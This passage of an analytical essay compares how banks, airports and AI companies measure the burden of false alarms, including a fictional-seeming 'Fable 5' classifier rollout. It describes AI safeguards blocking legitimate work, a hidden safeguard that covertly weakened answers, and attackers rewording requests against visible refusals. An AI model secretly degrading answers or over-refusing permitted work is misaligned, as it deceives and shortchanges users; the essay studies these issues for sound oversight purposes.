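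Models like these are cost-sensitive, meaning that they weigh each kind of mistake by its cost. That cost depends heavily on whose losses are counted. Wedge and colleagues counted the bank's losses, assuming that half of the wrongly declined sales never return to the bank's card and that the bank loses its 1.75% fee on those. A wrong decline on a €100 purchase therefore costs the bank about 88 cents on average, while a missed fraud costs it €100. By the threshold rule given earlier, the bank should decline any payment with more than about a 0.9% chance of fraud.

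The €319,422 in the table is therefore a tiny part of the disruption. It corresponds to about €36.5 million of legitimate purchases that BBVA's system would have stopped, and it excludes the shops' lost profits and the customers' wasted time.

A shop would do the sum differently. Suppose it makes €20 on a €100 sale, loses half of the sales that it wrongly declines, and bears the full €100 when it misses a fraud. A wrong decline costs it €10 on average, so it should block when the risk is above 9%. But it may also lose the customer. Wedge and colleagues cite a survey by the research firm Javelin in which 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a decline. If each of those customers would have brought the shop another €150 in profit, a wrong decline costs €48 more:

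- Threshold counting only the sale: 10 ÷ (10 + 100) = 9%.
- Threshold counting the customer too: 58 ÷ (58 + 100) = 37%.

The 37% is probably too high, since some of those shoppers would have left anyway. Tax and colleagues warn that other costs, such as damage to a company's reputation, are hard to quantify. An AI company using BBVA's approach would count its lost subscriptions but not the afternoon the analyst lost.

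### The industry's enormous totals

The research firm Aite Group projected that false declines would total $443 billion in 2021, nearly 70 times the projected loss from e-commerce fraud. ClearSale's *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud* discloses that ClearSale sponsored the research, which drew on 100 US e-commerce executives. Experian's *The E-Commerce Fraud Enigma* (2024) cites a later figure from Aite's successor firm, an average false-decline rate of 1.16%. Applied to US online sales of $960 billion in 2021, that rate gives about $11 billion, one fortieth of the projection. If the projection covered only the United States, it would have equaled 46% of those sales.

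An older pair of figures is cited just as widely. Wedge and colleagues cite Javelin's estimate of $118 billion in blocked sales against $9 billion in card fraud, from a report published in 2015. ClearSale gives the same two numbers for 2016, while PYMNTS's *The Truth About False Positives’ 3X Factor* dates the $9 billion to 2014. Verifi, a payments company, quotes a much lower estimate of $8.6 billion for 2016. Part of the gap arises because that estimate covers only e-commerce merchants, and PYMNTS places 31% of false positives in e-commerce and 57% in physical stores. But 31% of $118 billion is about $37 billion, over four times Verifi's figure.

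Such totals rely on surveys of people who mostly can't know how many payments were wrongly declined. PYMNTS's *Nearly 60% of Firms Say Failed Payments Are Expensive to Track* reports a study with the payments company Nuvei, which estimated that false declines cost US firms $81 billion in 2023. Over 80% of the 300 executives surveyed said it was hard to pinpoint why payments failed, and executives who can't tell why a payment failed can't say how many failed by mistake. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* puts the loss at $50 billion. It reports that 47% of merchants think "up to 5%" of legitimate orders are wrongly declined, a range that includes zero.

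Even an accurate total of blocked sales would overstate the damage to the economy, because many buyers pay another way or buy from another shop.

### Regulators count the fraud

EU law gives banks and payment companies a good reason to keep fraud low. They must normally check a customer's identity with two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, which the law calls strong customer authentication. Under the rules on EUR-Lex, a provider may skip this check for low-risk online card payments if its fraud rate is low enough:

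| Payment | Highest fraud rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments. The provider calculates it each quarter, and an auditor checks it. A provider that exceeds the limit for payments of a given size must report it immediately, and loses the exemption for payments of that size after exceeding the limit for two quarters in a row.

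Providers must also record how often they use each exemption, but the list of required data doesn't include false declines. A declined payment moves no money, so it normally drops out of both halves of the fraud rate. Suppose a provider handles €1,000,000 of payments under €100, including €1,500 of fraud. Its rate is 0.15%, which is too high. It then declines the riskiest €20,000, of which €500 is fraud:

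- New fraud rate: €1,000 ÷ €980,000 = 0.10%.
- Legitimate payments declined: €19,500, which the provider doesn't have to report.

The provider now qualifies for the exemption after turning away €39 of honest purchases for each €1 of fraud it stopped. Banks and shops both lose money on declined sales, which limits this somewhat. In Visa's *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, over four in ten merchants rated the share of payments that get authorised as extremely important. That share is only a proxy for wrongly declined payments, because banks also decline payments when the account is empty.

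The proposed Payment Services Regulation would leave the asymmetry largely in place. The reporting article in the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires yearly statistics on fraud, including refunds paid and refused, but does not list a count of wrongly blocked payments. Individual customers would get more information, because the payer's bank must tell the payer immediately and free of charge if the recipient's bank sends a transfer back on suspicion of fraud. PwC Legal notes that the regulation also makes providers strictly liable for failures in monitoring, which gives them another reason to block payments. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman (2026) in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, but Parliament still has to vote before the regulation can become law.

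As a result, public figures reveal more about fraud than about false declines. According to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026), Ireland's central bank reported that fraudulent payments rose 27.2% in 2025 to €179.04 million, and it used the rise to call for stronger safeguards. Without a matching figure for false declines, nobody can tell how many legitimate payments those safeguards would stop. It is unclear whether any regulator outside the EU requires such a figure.

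### Which AI requests could enter a hold-out

Card fraud suits a hold-out because a released payment can lose little more than its own value, and the company learns within about two months whether it was fraudulent. The damage from a harmful AI answer has no such limit, because the user can copy the answer and reuse it for years. There is also no equivalent of a cardholder to report it.

For the worst harms, a hold-out would be dangerous, and the company would learn almost nothing from it. Suppose one in 100,000 blocked biology requests would lead to a disaster if the model answered it, and the company lets 1,000 through each month. This would cause a disaster about every eight years on average, and the company would record no harm until the first one.

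AI requests have no equivalent of a chargeback, so answering a blocked request doesn't reveal whether it was harmful. Reviewers still have to judge a sample, which they can do without releasing anything. An AI hold-out adds evidence about the burden on users, because some of the work that the safeguard would have interrupted is randomly chosen to go ahead.

The company can't release only the harmless requests, because its classifier has just failed to identify them. It has to choose by the kind of task and the score, and accept that some harmful requests will get through. So it should judge each kind of request by the worst harm it could plausibly do.

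| Blocked request | Could it enter a hold-out? |
|---|---|
| Analysing server logs, or explaining a lab result | Yes |
| Scanning publicly accessible systems, with a score just above the threshold | Yes, for a small share |
| Penetration testing | Only for vetted users with the system owner's permission |
| Writing ransomware, or biology that could help make a weapon | No |

The company should also make the random choice once per user rather than at every attempt. If each attempt had a 5% chance of release, somebody who sent a blocked request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer. A thief can exploit a payment hold-out this way too, but has to buy a new card number for each try.

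One kind of hold-out adds no risk beyond what the company already accepts. Before switching on a stricter classifier, the company can run it silently for a few weeks on requests that it currently answers, record what the classifier would have blocked, and have reviewers read a random sample. Anthropic could have used this method to measure how much routine coding its July classifier would interrupt, but it would have had to leave a known way around its safeguards open in the meantime.

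## How airport screening counts false alarms and delay

Airports find out about false alarms more easily than about missed weapons, whereas banks find out about missed fraud more easily than about false declines. When a scanner raises an alarm, an officer searches the passenger or opens the bag, and within minutes both of them know whether the alarm was false, but usually nobody finds out if a weapon gets through.

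Screening burdens harmless travellers in three ways. Some set off an alarm and have to be searched. Everyone waits in line. A few face extra checks, or can't board, because the system confuses them with someone on a watch list. Each burden needs its own measure, because hiring more officers would shorten the line without preventing any false alarms.

### False alarms

One of the largest public tests of body scanners ran at Hamburg airport from September 2010 to July 2011. More than 800,000 people volunteered to walk through two scanners of a type that dozens of US airports already used, according to Good Morning America. Almost nobody in such a crowd carries a weapon, so nearly every alarm is false and the false-alarm rate is roughly alarms divided by scans. The published rates differ widely. The table combines two reports cited in DW's *Sub-par scanning* with interior ministry figures that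 a forum post, *Germany*, quotes from the German press.

| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | "Real" false alarms | 5% |
| Interior ministry | "Unnecessary" alarms, caused by sweat or folds in clothing | 49% |
| Police report | More than one needless alarm | 35% of 730,000 cases |
| *Welt am Sonntag*, a newspaper | Unnecessary alarms | 7 in 10 cases |

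Part of the spread in false-alarm rates comes from how a false alarm is defined. The ministry seems to have called an alarm "unnecessary" if the scanner reacted to something harmless, such as a pleat, and a "real" false alarm if there was nothing to react to. Passengers faced a search in both cases, but the 5% figure leaves out nine in ten of these alarms.

The German interior minister said that the scanners detected threats well but were not yet suitable for general use, and the federal police rejected them until the software improved. Germany treated false alarms as enough reason to hold back an effective safeguard.

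ProPublica's *Sweating Bullets* found false-alarm rates of about a quarter to a half in other countries and in US tests from before 2001. It found only one report of a rate for scanners that use X-rays, from Manchester Airport in the UK. The airport put the rate below 5% after scanning more than 2.5 million people, including passengers who had left keys in their pockets. The airport's spokesman, who gave the figure, had an interest in reporting a low rate, but the difference in technology may also explain much of the gap.

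The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most American checkpoints, has paid less attention to false alarms. *TSA Needs to Improve Monitoring of the Deployed Advanced Imaging Technology System* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, lists four requirements for body scanners: they must detect hidden threats at a set rate, screen an average of 150 passengers an hour, work 98.5% of the time and injure nobody. None of these limits false alarms. At 150 passengers an hour, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean seven or eight needless searches an hour, and a 49% rate more than seventy.

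TSA keeps the required detection rate secret, which makes sense because an attacker could use the figure. But the secrecy also hid that TSA didn't know whether its scanners still met the requirement in airports. The inspector general found that TSA had not measured this after installing them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already recommended that TSA record what officers found when they searched passengers after an alarm, and use the results to calculate the cost of false alarms (GAO, 2014). GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

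A TSA official later told Congress that a new algorithm had cut scanners' false alarms by 50%, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*. As with Anthropic's percentage cuts, readers can't tell how common false alarms still are without the starting rate.

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, cite a false-alarm rate of almost 30% for the explosive-detection machines that US airports installed to screen checked bags after the 2001 attacks. Each machine handled 150 to 200 bags an hour, so officers would have had to recheck about 45 to 60 of them.

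### Waiting time and its price

TSA requires its larger airports to measure the wait in every lane during every hour of operation and send the results to headquarters daily, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2018). But Transit Barometer's *TSA Wait Times* (2026) reports that TSA publishes no live wait times for any airport, so travellers depend on the airports' own feeds.

TSA aims to keep waits in standard lanes to 30 minutes or less. HSToday reports that GAO found 28 large airports met this target 99% of the time from 2015 to 2017. That period includes the spring of 2016, when lines grew so long that TSA changed how it allocated staff. The 99% figure may be so high because it gives a quiet hour the same weight as a busy one. Suppose 100 passengers wait 5 minutes each in one hour and 900 wait 30 minutes each in the next. The average over the two hours is 17.5 minutes, but the average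 over passengers is 27.5.

The share of passengers who wait less than a set time is also a very poor measure of the total time lost. On 16 January 2019, during a government shutdown, TSA screened 1.79 million passengers. TSA (2019) announced that 95.4% of them waited less than 15 minutes and 99.9% less than 30. The table gives the lowest and highest total hours of waiting that fit those figures, assuming that nobody waited more than an hour.

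| Wait | Passengers | Fewest hours | Most hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 1,708,000 | 0 | 427,000 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 80,600 | 20,100 | 40,300 |
| Over 30 minutes | 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,790,000 | 21,000 | 469,000 |

Economists convert hours of waiting into money by multiplying them by what an hour is worth to the traveller, known as the value of time. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, used $48 for business travellers and $42 for others, in 1995 prices, according to Cato Institute's *Antiterrorist Rhetoric*. If 40% of passengers travel on business, as a 2001 national survey found, the average is $44.40 an hour. At that rate, the waiting on that day in 2019 cost between $0.9 million and $21 million. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the people who waited less than 15 minutes, whom the official figures present as a success, and publishing the average wait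 would remove most of it.

The estimate also depends on how travellers' time is valued. Blalock and colleagues used a survey in which business travellers said they would pay $37 to save an hour and other travellers said $17. Using the average of $25 an hour would cut both ends of the estimate by 44%.

Queue times also leave out the extra time passengers allow in case the line is long. After new security measures in the 1990s, the FAA and the airlines recommended arriving 30 minutes earlier than usual. The Cato Institute multiplied those 30 minutes by 390 million trips a year and put the cost at about $9 billion. If everyone who flew on that January day in 2019 had allowed an extra 30 minutes, the total would have been 895,000 hours, almost twice the highest possible figure for the queue. This is an upper estimate, because some would have ignored the advice and others could have worked at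 the gate. Precautions against AI safeguards, such as keeping a second model ready, also take time, even in months without a block.

Long airport security queues can have causes other than strict rules. Turtz (2026), in *SPP and TSA-operated US airport security wait times*, writes that long lines formed at some TSA-run airports in March 2026, while 20 airports with private screeners reportedly had none. Private screeners have to follow the same procedures as TSA's, so something else, such as staffing, must explain the difference.

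### Travellers mistaken for suspects

A traveller who has repeated trouble at US airports or borders can apply online to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, or DHS TRIP. The programme gives each applicant a number to track the case and, according to DHS's *Step 3*, writes to those who need to send more documents. If the case seems to involve the terrorist watch list, the FBI-run centre that maintains the list reviews the case. When the process ends, the applicant gets a letter, which may say that the government has corrected its records. If the problem was a mistaken match, TSA adds the traveller to a list of cleared people, who should have no further trouble if they enter their number when booking a flight.

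US citizens, nationals and permanent residents submitted roughly 20,000 applications between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) gives the outcomes of those that involved the watchlist.

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| No connection with the watch list | about 19,700 |
| On the list, and stayed there | 171 |
| On the list, and removed | 88 |
| On the list, and moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 |
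| Mistaken for someone on the list | 21 |

GAO found that 268 applicants, or 1.3%, were real matches to the terrorist watchlist, and only 21 had been mistaken for someone on it. The department's explanation, quoted by the law firm MyAttorneyUSA, is that 99% of applicants "are not on the terrorist watchlist, but are misidentified as people who are". GAO's count fits the first part of that statement but seems to contradict the second, because most applicants who weren't on the watchlist had met some other problem, such as random selection for extra screening. An AI company could make the same mistake if it classed every complaint about a bad answer as a complaint about its safeguards.

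The 88 removals, a third of the applicants who were on the list, are harder to interpret. Just Security notes that they may point to widespread errors or just to new information. GAO explains that a listing can be justified at first and stop being justified later, for instance when someone breaks off contact with a suspect. A count of successful appeals therefore includes both listings that were wrong from the start and listings that became outdated.

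Figures on how long cases take are old and hard to compare. DHS (2010) gave a median of 64 days, including the time applicants took to send documents, and argued that a few very long cases made the average meaningless. According to GAO, the programme was nevertheless using an average as its target by 2014, and cut that target from 93 days to 78. Appeals took about 276 days on average from 2011 to 2013; the later goal was 92. In 2025 GAO was still asking the agencies to set overall time limits for watch-list cases.

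The 21 confirmed mistakes are a minimum. The government normally refuses to say whether someone is on the list, so a traveller who gets extra screening can't tell whether the cause was a mistaken match or chance, and may see no reason to apply to DHS TRIP. Others will put up with the delay or stop flying. DHS TRIP also can't help people whom TSA confuses with passengers on another kind of list that it builds from intelligence-based rules, although TSA says its procedures limit the effects on them. Nobody has published the number of mistaken matches at checkpoints, so the share that leads to a complaint can't be calculated.

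### Passengers who drove instead

People who avoid a safeguard altogether set off no alarm, wait in no line and file no complaint. Blalock and colleagues made the clearest attempt to count them. US airports began screening all checked bags at different times in 2002, which let the economists compare airports that had started with airports that hadn't:

- Effect of screening = change in passengers at airports that started − change over the same period at airports that had not.

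A study of a 10% sample of domestic airline tickets from 1999 to 2003 found that baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6% at all airports and 9% at the fifty busiest. The reduction was about 16% for trips under 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is easiest. The federal takeover of passenger screening had no clear effect.

An airport that started screening might have lost passengers for some other reason, such as a weak local economy. To check, the economists looked at people changing planes at the same airports, who didn't go through security there, and found no drop in their numbers. Neither fares nor the number of flights changed enough to explain the result. The size of the effect is also plausible. If screening added 30 minutes, valued at $25 an hour, it raised the full cost of a typical trip by 3.8%. Earlier research on how travellers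 respond to prices suggests that this would reduce demand by about 6%. The economists assumed the 30 minutes because they couldn't find a measurement.

The estimate of road deaths takes three more steps:

- Round trips not taken in the last quarter of 2002: 3.2 million.
- Flights not boarded, at 2.7 per trip: about 8.6 million.
- Extra road deaths, at 15 per million flights not boarded: about 129.

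The estimate of 129 deaths is much less certain than the fall in passengers. The statistical uncertainty in the 6% fall alone gives a range of about 30 to 230 deaths. The calculation also applies the fall to all passengers in the last quarter of 2002, although, according to the study, baggage screening did not begin at 33 of the 50 busiest airports until 1 January 2003. The 129 is therefore closer to an estimate for a full quarter of screening everywhere than a count for that quarter.

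The 15 deaths per million come from the same economists' research on the months after the attacks, when many people were afraid to fly. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported an early estimate of 1,200 deaths and quoted Blalock's explanation that people were either afraid or put off by "the security hassles". A later version, *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, put the toll at 344 a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in all. These totals include the effects of fear, so they don't measure deaths caused by screening alone.

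Some of the deaths may have had nothing to do with flying. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) describes research that found 1,018 more road deaths than expected in the three months after the attacks, or about 339 a month. That is close to the 344, but the largest increase was on local roads rather than the interstate highways people would mainly use instead of flying. If local driving became more dangerous for another reason, 15 deaths per million is too high.

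*Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a calculation that attributes 500 deaths a year to airport security, valued at $3.2 billion a year and $32 billion over a decade. The 500 looks like Blalock and colleagues' 129 multiplied by four. They couldn't measure the effect beyond early 2003 and expected it to fade as airports reduced the inconvenience, so their study doesn't support a ten-year total.

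Shorter inspection times can win passengers back to airlines, but the benefit levels off. In a simulation of several routes, *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* found that airlines' share of travel rose from about 32% to 49% when inspection time fell from two hours to ten minutes. Ten minutes was little better for travellers than twenty, so that last reduction may not be worth paying for.

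An AI company could copy the main comparison by introducing a stricter classifier to different groups of customers on different dates and comparing how much security work each group brought before and after. Work that the classifier never interrupts, such as translation, could serve as the control, as passengers changing planes did. This would reveal requests that people had stopped making. The economists had a national database of fatal crashes, but there is no similar record of work that professionals do more slowly by hand, so the consequences would be harder to trace.

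### Trusted travellers

TSA PreCheck offers quicker screening in separate lanes to travellers whom TSA considers low-risk, much as vetted access gives some professionals an AI model with looser safeguards. FlightQueue's *State of TSA* (2026) recorded an average PreCheck wait of 4.9 minutes at 41 airports in one week of April, and at one airport the PreCheck line moved seven times faster than the standard one.

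A short PreCheck line doesn't show that the scheme saves time overall, because its lanes use officers who could be working other lanes. Suppose everyone waits 15 minutes without PreCheck. With it, 27% of passengers wait 5 minutes and the other 73% wait 18. The average falls to 14.5 minutes, but nearly three quarters of passengers wait longer. To find out whether this happens, TSA would have to compare the waits of all passengers at similar airports with more and fewer PreCheck lanes.

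The scheme contributed to longer lines in 2016. TSA had planned its staffing assuming that 50% of passengers would use quicker screening, but only 27% did. If the total number of passengers was as expected, standard lanes had to handle 46% more people than planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Waiting in Queue* names the overestimate as a possible cause of the staff shortage, along with the growing number of officers leaving. An AI company that expected most security professionals to join its access programme could similarly set its public safeguards too strictly for the many who didn't.

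As of November 2015, TSA had a goal of getting 25 million people onto its PreCheck lists, according to GAO. Membership is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how long members or other travelers wait.

Some people can't join PreCheck however long they are willing to wait. According to GAO's watch-list report, the list includes people who don't meet the standard for suspicion themselves but are connected to somebody who does, and TSA may reject them. They usually don't know they are on the list, so a rejected applicant may not know what to dispute.

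## Why companies' own figures can mislead

Customers want an AI model that rarely interrupts them, and they can switch to a competitor. Governments, courts and critics care more about harmful requests that safeguards fail to stop. An AI company's figures reach both audiences, so the company has a reason to play down the interruptions when addressing customers and stress its caution when addressing the others.

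Anthropic did both in one sentence when it launched Fable 5, saying that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. It had a lot to lose with either audience. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic expected its 30-day data retention rule to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises customers that they can keep zero retention and remarks that some other recent models have required them to give it up.

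Anthropic's choice of which error to quantify shows the government's influence. Two of its announcements each gave a figure only for the error their readers cared about. After the export controls in June, Anthropic said that its new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that government researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but it gave no rate for the extra harmless requests the classifier would block. Five weeks later, in an announcement addressed to frustrated users, it put the fall in biology fallbacks at about 85%, but said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

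### One test, three error rates

A company can choose a flattering figure without stating anything false. The anonymous test of Fable 5 in June shows how much room there is. Fable blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, and all 43 were among the 60 on biology, virology, chemistry and medicine. If the launch policy, which blocked most biology and chemistry, covered all 60, the same results give three different rates:

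| What counts as a mistake | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless question | 43 of 120 | 36% |
| Blocking a harmless question on biology, chemistry or medicine | 43 of 60 | 72% |
| Blocking a question the launch policy meant to allow | 0 of 60 | 0% |

The first two rates define a false positive the same way but have different denominators, while the third uses a different definition. Anthropic's August post uses both definitions.

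The meaning of a definition can also change even if its wording doesn't. In its July policy, Anthropic aims to stop Fable from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, the same request becomes less risky under the policy. A block that was intended in July could therefore be a false positive by December.

The choice of users and dates also affects the reported figures. Including people who never ask about security lowers the rate, and measuring from the strictest month makes a later improvement look larger. The results also depend on who labels the sample. Suppose Anthropic's staff and a group of penetration testers each review the same 1,000 blocks. They agree that 100 were mistakes and 600 were correct, but only the testers call the other 300 mistakes. The company could report that 10% of its blocks were wrong using the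 staff's labels, or 40% using the testers' labels.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The launch post for Fable 5 listed three areas that its classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised that users would be told whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus. The post left out a fourth area, which was described in the 319-page system card and covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the system card's passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

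For these requests, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. The card named three ways of doing this:

- changing the prompt;
- adding "steering vectors", which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction;
- fine-tuning a small part of the model.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up rival developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the developers it feared most to ignore the ban.

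Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Sessions with weakened answers involved no fallback, so they would have counted among the more than 95% that the launch post presented as uninterrupted.

Protests against the policy began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

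Anthropic gave way within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

### Why outsiders couldn't measure it

Users can count the times a safeguard visibly blocks them. For example, Anthropic returns a reason and a category with each blocked API request, and OpenAI returns a specific error code when it suspends access over suspicious cybersecurity activity. When a safeguard is hidden, users receive only an answer, which may be worse than the model could have given. To check whether it is worse, they would need the same model's answer without the safeguard.

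Users can sometimes catch a hidden switch to another model. In February 2026, a Codex user reported that the tool had become slower and felt different, and that its logs listed GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex (*Ask HN*, 2026). A cybersecurity check had probably rerouted the user's requests. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes OpenAI's plan to start notifying users when such checks reroute them. Checking the model name would not have exposed the change to Fable, because Anthropic weakened the answers without switching models.

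Researchers have better tools than a log, but these need a trustworthy original for comparison. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with the official model's to check whether the reseller has swapped an expensive model for a cheap one. The method caught all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. But with Fable's hidden safeguard, Anthropic had altered the official model itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also recognise test questions, or mix weakened answers with normal ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did either, but an outsider couldn't have ruled it out.

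Complaints wouldn't have revealed the errors either. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, argues that users had helped improve earlier classifiers by reporting mistakes, but can't report mistakes they can't see. It also reports that, when asked, almost none of the writer's friends in AI safety research could tell whether their work would set off the safeguard, and that they hesitated to use Fable at all. The safeguard therefore put off people whose requests it might never have affected, and this effect wouldn't appear in any log.

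One comment on the essay suggests how a user could have missed a false positive while the safeguard was hidden. After the safeguard became visible, the commenter was checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when Fable switched to Opus 4.8. The work was still good, and the commenter wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

An intervention rate that counts only visible blocks would have been zero for the hidden safeguard and higher for the visible one. A company that wants a low rate therefore has a reason to hide its safeguards, even though users are better off knowing about them.

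### Why a visible safeguard may block more harmless work

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

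The reasoning is that an attacker who sees each refusal can reword the request, try again and keep whatever gets closer. The essay on silent safeguards describes an automated method of doing this, published by the UK AI Security Institute. To withstand it, a company also has to block many similar requests, some of which come from harmless users. An attacker who gets a slightly worse answer every time learns much less. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

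The trade-off is probably real, but only Anthropic could check the claim of "very few false positives", and without complaints from users it would have had less evidence than usual. The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't use a silent safeguard for cybersecurity, where the danger seems greater, if silence works so well. When the company made the safeguard visible, it removed the 0.03% estimate from that passage of the system card and wrote instead that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Users could now count their own blocks but no longer had a percentage to compare them with.

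### Bias on the other side

People who complain about safeguards have interests too. A user who wants a looser filter benefits from making every block sound absurd, and rarely has to publish the request that was blocked. Companies that sell unrestricted models benefit when a rival's refusal rate looks high.

Attackers also pose as defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. An attacker can also report a correct block as a mistake. A company that counted every such report as a false positive would overstate its errors, and loosening the classifier in response would help the attacker.

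Researchers have to check the underlying requests, because averaging a company's low figure with a critic's high one won't necessarily cancel out their biases, which may differ in size.

### Meeting a target the wrong way

If a regulator or a large customer sets a limit on false positives, the easiest way to meet it is to block less. The table extends the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them malicious. All the numbers are invented.

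| Classifier setting | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate | Malicious requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 0.5% | 99 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 0.1% | 98 |
| Loose | 100 | 0.01% | 70 |

Limiting the false positive rate to 0.1% lets through only one more malicious request here, but limiting it to 0.01% lets through another 28. Anyone who saw only the false positive rate would think the loose setting (0.01%) ten times better than the medium one (0.1%).

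A company could also meet the limit by making its policy stricter. If it prohibits network scanning, blocks on legitimate scans become intended and no longer count as false positives. The false positive rate falls, but an analyst scanning her own network gets no more help than before. The company could also weaken answers without telling users, as Anthropic did with AI development, so that there are no blocks to count.

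### Both error rates, on a fixed basis

If companies published the false positive rate next to the share of harmful requests missed, for the same classifier at the same setting, readers could spot the loose setting in the table. But while a company can estimate false positives from real traffic, it usually has to estimate misses from test attacks it chose itself. Anthropic's 99% applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has reported. Outside testers should choose at least some of the attacks.

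Both rates could improve even as a stricter policy blocked more lawful work. Detecting this requires a third figure that counts all blocks on legitimate professional work, whether or not the company intended them.

If a company had to keep the same denominator, it couldn't switch between counting sessions and counting requests, or leave out a product with unflattering results. If it has a good reason to change the definition, it can publish one month's results under both definitions. The mix of users will still change, though. For example, frustrated security analysts may leave, which would make the rate look better.

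A fixed set of test requests avoids that problem because it doesn't change when people leave, but the company could tune its classifier to those requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a similar risk, in which a provider recognises an auditor's unusual queries and sends them to the model it advertises. The testers should keep the requests secret, make them look like ordinary work and replace some of them each time.

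### Outside professionals as judges

A company could draw a random sample of blocked requests, remove identifying details, and ask outside professionals to judge them. Security analysts would judge the security requests, and biologists would judge the biology requests. Each judge would say whether the request looks like lawful work in their field and, separately, whether the company's written policy allows it. The answers would distinguish legitimate requests blocked by mistake from those the company meant to block.

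These judges may be too generous to their own profession, and a skilled attacker may fool them. The organisers can measure this by mixing in some requests that they know to be legitimate and some that testers wrote while posing as defenders. They can then correct the result:

- True share legitimate = (*s* − *a*) ÷ (*g* − *a*), where the judges accept a share *s* of the real sample, *g* of the known legitimate requests and *a* of the planted attacks.

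Suppose the judges accept 80% of the real sample, 95% of the known legitimate requests and 30% of the planted attacks. The corrected share of legitimate requests in the real sample is (80 − 30) ÷ (95 − 30), or 77%. If the judges had accepted 60% of the planted attacks, it would be (80 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60), or 57%. The correction works only if the planted attacks are about as convincing as real ones.

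### Auditors with secure access

Fable's hidden safeguard blocked nothing, so a panel that reads blocked requests would have missed it, but an auditor with access inside the company could have seen it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent firms check AI companies' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework".

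The proposal is about safety and security, but the same access would let an auditor check how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. The auditor could recalculate the published rates from the original logs and ask for a list of every safeguard, including any that act without notifying the user. To test one of these hidden safeguards, the auditor could run the same requests with it on and off and have experts compare the answers.

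An auditor paid by the company may be reluctant to upset it, and one who sees only prepared extracts can miss whatever the company left out. The auditor therefore needs the right to choose the dates and run its own searches. Its findings needn't expose the safeguards. For example, the public audit of the TSA's body scanners didn't reveal the required detection rate.

### What publication would tell an attacker

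Detailed figures could help attackers find the boundary between allowed and blocked requests. If a company published weekly block rates for narrowly defined tasks, a sudden fall after an update would show attackers which filter had become easier to pass. Exact score thresholds and examples of requests that barely got through would help them even more.

Attackers can already learn a lot by testing which requests a visible safeguard blocks, so publishing the yearly rate of blocked requests for malware analysts would tell them very little more. Anthropic's July policy already lists dozens of uses that its classifiers should block or allow, without giving any thresholds. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold thresholds and borderline examples, but not to withhold every figure for a profession.

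Delaying publication further reduces the risk that the figures will help attackers. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards four times between the June launch and November, never more than ten weeks apart, so figures published three months late would mostly describe settings no longer in use. The delay would also make them less useful to a hospital choosing a model today.

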